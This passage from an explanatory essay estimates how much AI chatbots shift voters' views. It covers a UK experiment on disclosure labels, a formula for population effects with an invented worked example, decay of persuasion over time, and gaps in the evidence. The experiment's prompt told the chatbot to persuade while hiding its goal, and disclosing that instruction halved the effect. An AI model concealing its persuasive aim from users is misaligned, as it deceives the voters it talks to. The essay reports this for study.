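Even people who reply may be harder to persuade if they know what the chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults and a GPT-5.6 model. The study used 60 issues on which the UK persuasion experiments had found fairly large effects, and the prompt that had worked best in them, an instruction to use facts and not reveal its goal. All participants had the same kind of conversation, but the information they saw on the survey page varied.

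| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

These figures are changes from before the chat to after it, and every group had a persuasive chat. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair. The label alone probably made no difference, because at least 98% of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI.

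The full disclosure halved the effect, but it combined three pieces of information: which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had been told to hide its aim. Learning about that last instruction may have put people off more than the rest, so a campaign that hides nothing might lose less of its effect by being open.

However, a chatbot can still persuade voters who can guess whose side it is on. The survey presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the people who saw no label had good reason to expect one-sided arguments. They still moved 12.6 points. The Wisconsin texts invited questions about Taylor's record, and their political purpose was similarly easy to guess.

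Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say so in the first message, according to NPR. Roughly this kind of label had no effect on persuasion in this experiment. The rules could still matter, because a voter who learns from the first text that a bot sent it may not answer, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to stay for at least two rounds.

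### From participants to everyone

A disclosure can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence by making each conversation less persuasive or by reducing the number of conversations. To find the effect on a population, we need both numbers for every way people come into contact with a chatbot:

population effect = sum, over all types of interaction, of (share of people who have it × average effect on those people)

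Suppose a state is voting on a bond measure, and we score support for it from 0 to 100. Every number in the table is invented.

| Interaction | Share of people | Average effect on them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a campaign's chatbot that favours the bond | 1% | +6 points | +0.06 |
| Reading ordinary chatbot answers that lean slightly in favour | 30% | +0.5 points | +0.15 |
| Getting help to argue for the bond | 4% | +1 point | +0.04 |
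| Getting help to argue against it | 4% | −1 point | −0.04 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.21** |

Ordinary answers contribute more than the campaign's chatbot because they reach thirty times as many people, although the chatbot moves each person twelve times as far. If 5% of people answered the campaign, its contribution would rise to 0.30 points, the largest in the table. A campaign can also concentrate on one close district, where it might get many more replies per voter. If the other side ran an equally good chatbot, the two contributions would cancel out.

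The effects of the last two types of interaction add up to zero even though 8% of people have moved, so measuring issue polarization requires separate sums for supporters and opponents. The simple version also assumes that effects add up when one person has several kinds of interaction. If they don't, each combination needs its own row.

A slight lean in a chatbot's ordinary answers may come from what campaigns and parties publish rather than from the chatbot company. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) advises campaigns to add accurate, detailed material to the sources chatbots rely on, such as candidate statements and Ballotpedia pages. In the California governor's race, chatbots often cited the state's page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates the monitors tracked had submitted a statement. NOTUS's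 *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots presented the Republican economic argument more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggests that models repeat a party's message more clearly when the party states it consistently.

Two figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of ordinary chatbot answers across the electorate. In the UK survey described earlier, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The American experiment on default behaviour couldn't rule out an effect as large as about 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives at most about 0.18 points, which shows that a small effect needs a large audience before it matters. The experiment's best estimate was slightly below zero. The calculation combines two countries, two years and a few well-known issues, so it is a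 poor guide to the effect on an obscure ballot measure.

### Repetition and fading

Opinions drift back after a conversation. In the UK persuasion experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, a person who moves 6 points after talking to a campaign's chatbot will be 2.4 points from her original position after one month and about 1 point after two.

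When people use a chatbot regularly, one answer can affect their views before the effect of the last has faded. Suppose someone reads a slightly slanted answer every month for six months, each answer shifts her views by 0.5 points, and 40% of any effect remains a month later. Just after the sixth answer, the total shift is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 and so on, or about 0.83 points. If 30% of people read such answers, the average shift across the population is 0.25 points. A campaign chat that reached 1% of people a month earlier, and still had an effect of 2.4 points on them, would add 0.024 points to the average, about a tenth as much as the ordinary answers.

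A campaign can avoid most of the fading in a chatbot's effect by waiting until the last few days before the election. The Wisconsin texts, for example, offered help before people went "to the polls on Tuesday." We also don't know whether the sixth answer would move someone as much as the first. It may do less if they have heard the point before, or more if they have come to trust the chatbot, as Chen and colleagues expect people to do over time.

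### Which numbers do we have?

| Number needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Effect of a persuasive chat on paid participants | Measured many times |
| Share of voters who answer a campaign's chatbot | About 1% to 2% in a few campaigns, by their own or their vendors' count |
| Effect on voters who answer | Unknown |
| Share of people who ask chatbots about politics | Measured in surveys that disagree widely |
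| Effect of an ordinary answer | Measured in a few experiments, mostly small or undetectable |
| How much of a survey effect survives outside | Guessed; 1% to 60% for a video |
| Effect of repeated conversations over months | Mostly guessed |
| Number of people who see answers that others share | Mostly unknown |

The effect on paid participants is the best-measured number, so people may fill the gaps with whatever other figures are available. One error is to use a share of conversations as a share of people. If 30% of people read political answers, replacing that figure with the 0.5% of Claude conversations that were about politics would make the estimated contribution 60 times too small.

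Another error is to apply an experiment's average effect to the people who would choose the conversation. The 1% who answer a campaign's text may be undecided and curious, or they may only want to argue. If they moved 16 points or 2, as in the earlier example, the conversations would shift the average among everyone texted by 0.16 or 0.02 points.

The difference between the groups in an encouragement design already includes people who ignored the encouragement, so multiplying it by the share who used the chatbot would discount for those people twice and make a real effect look much smaller than it was.
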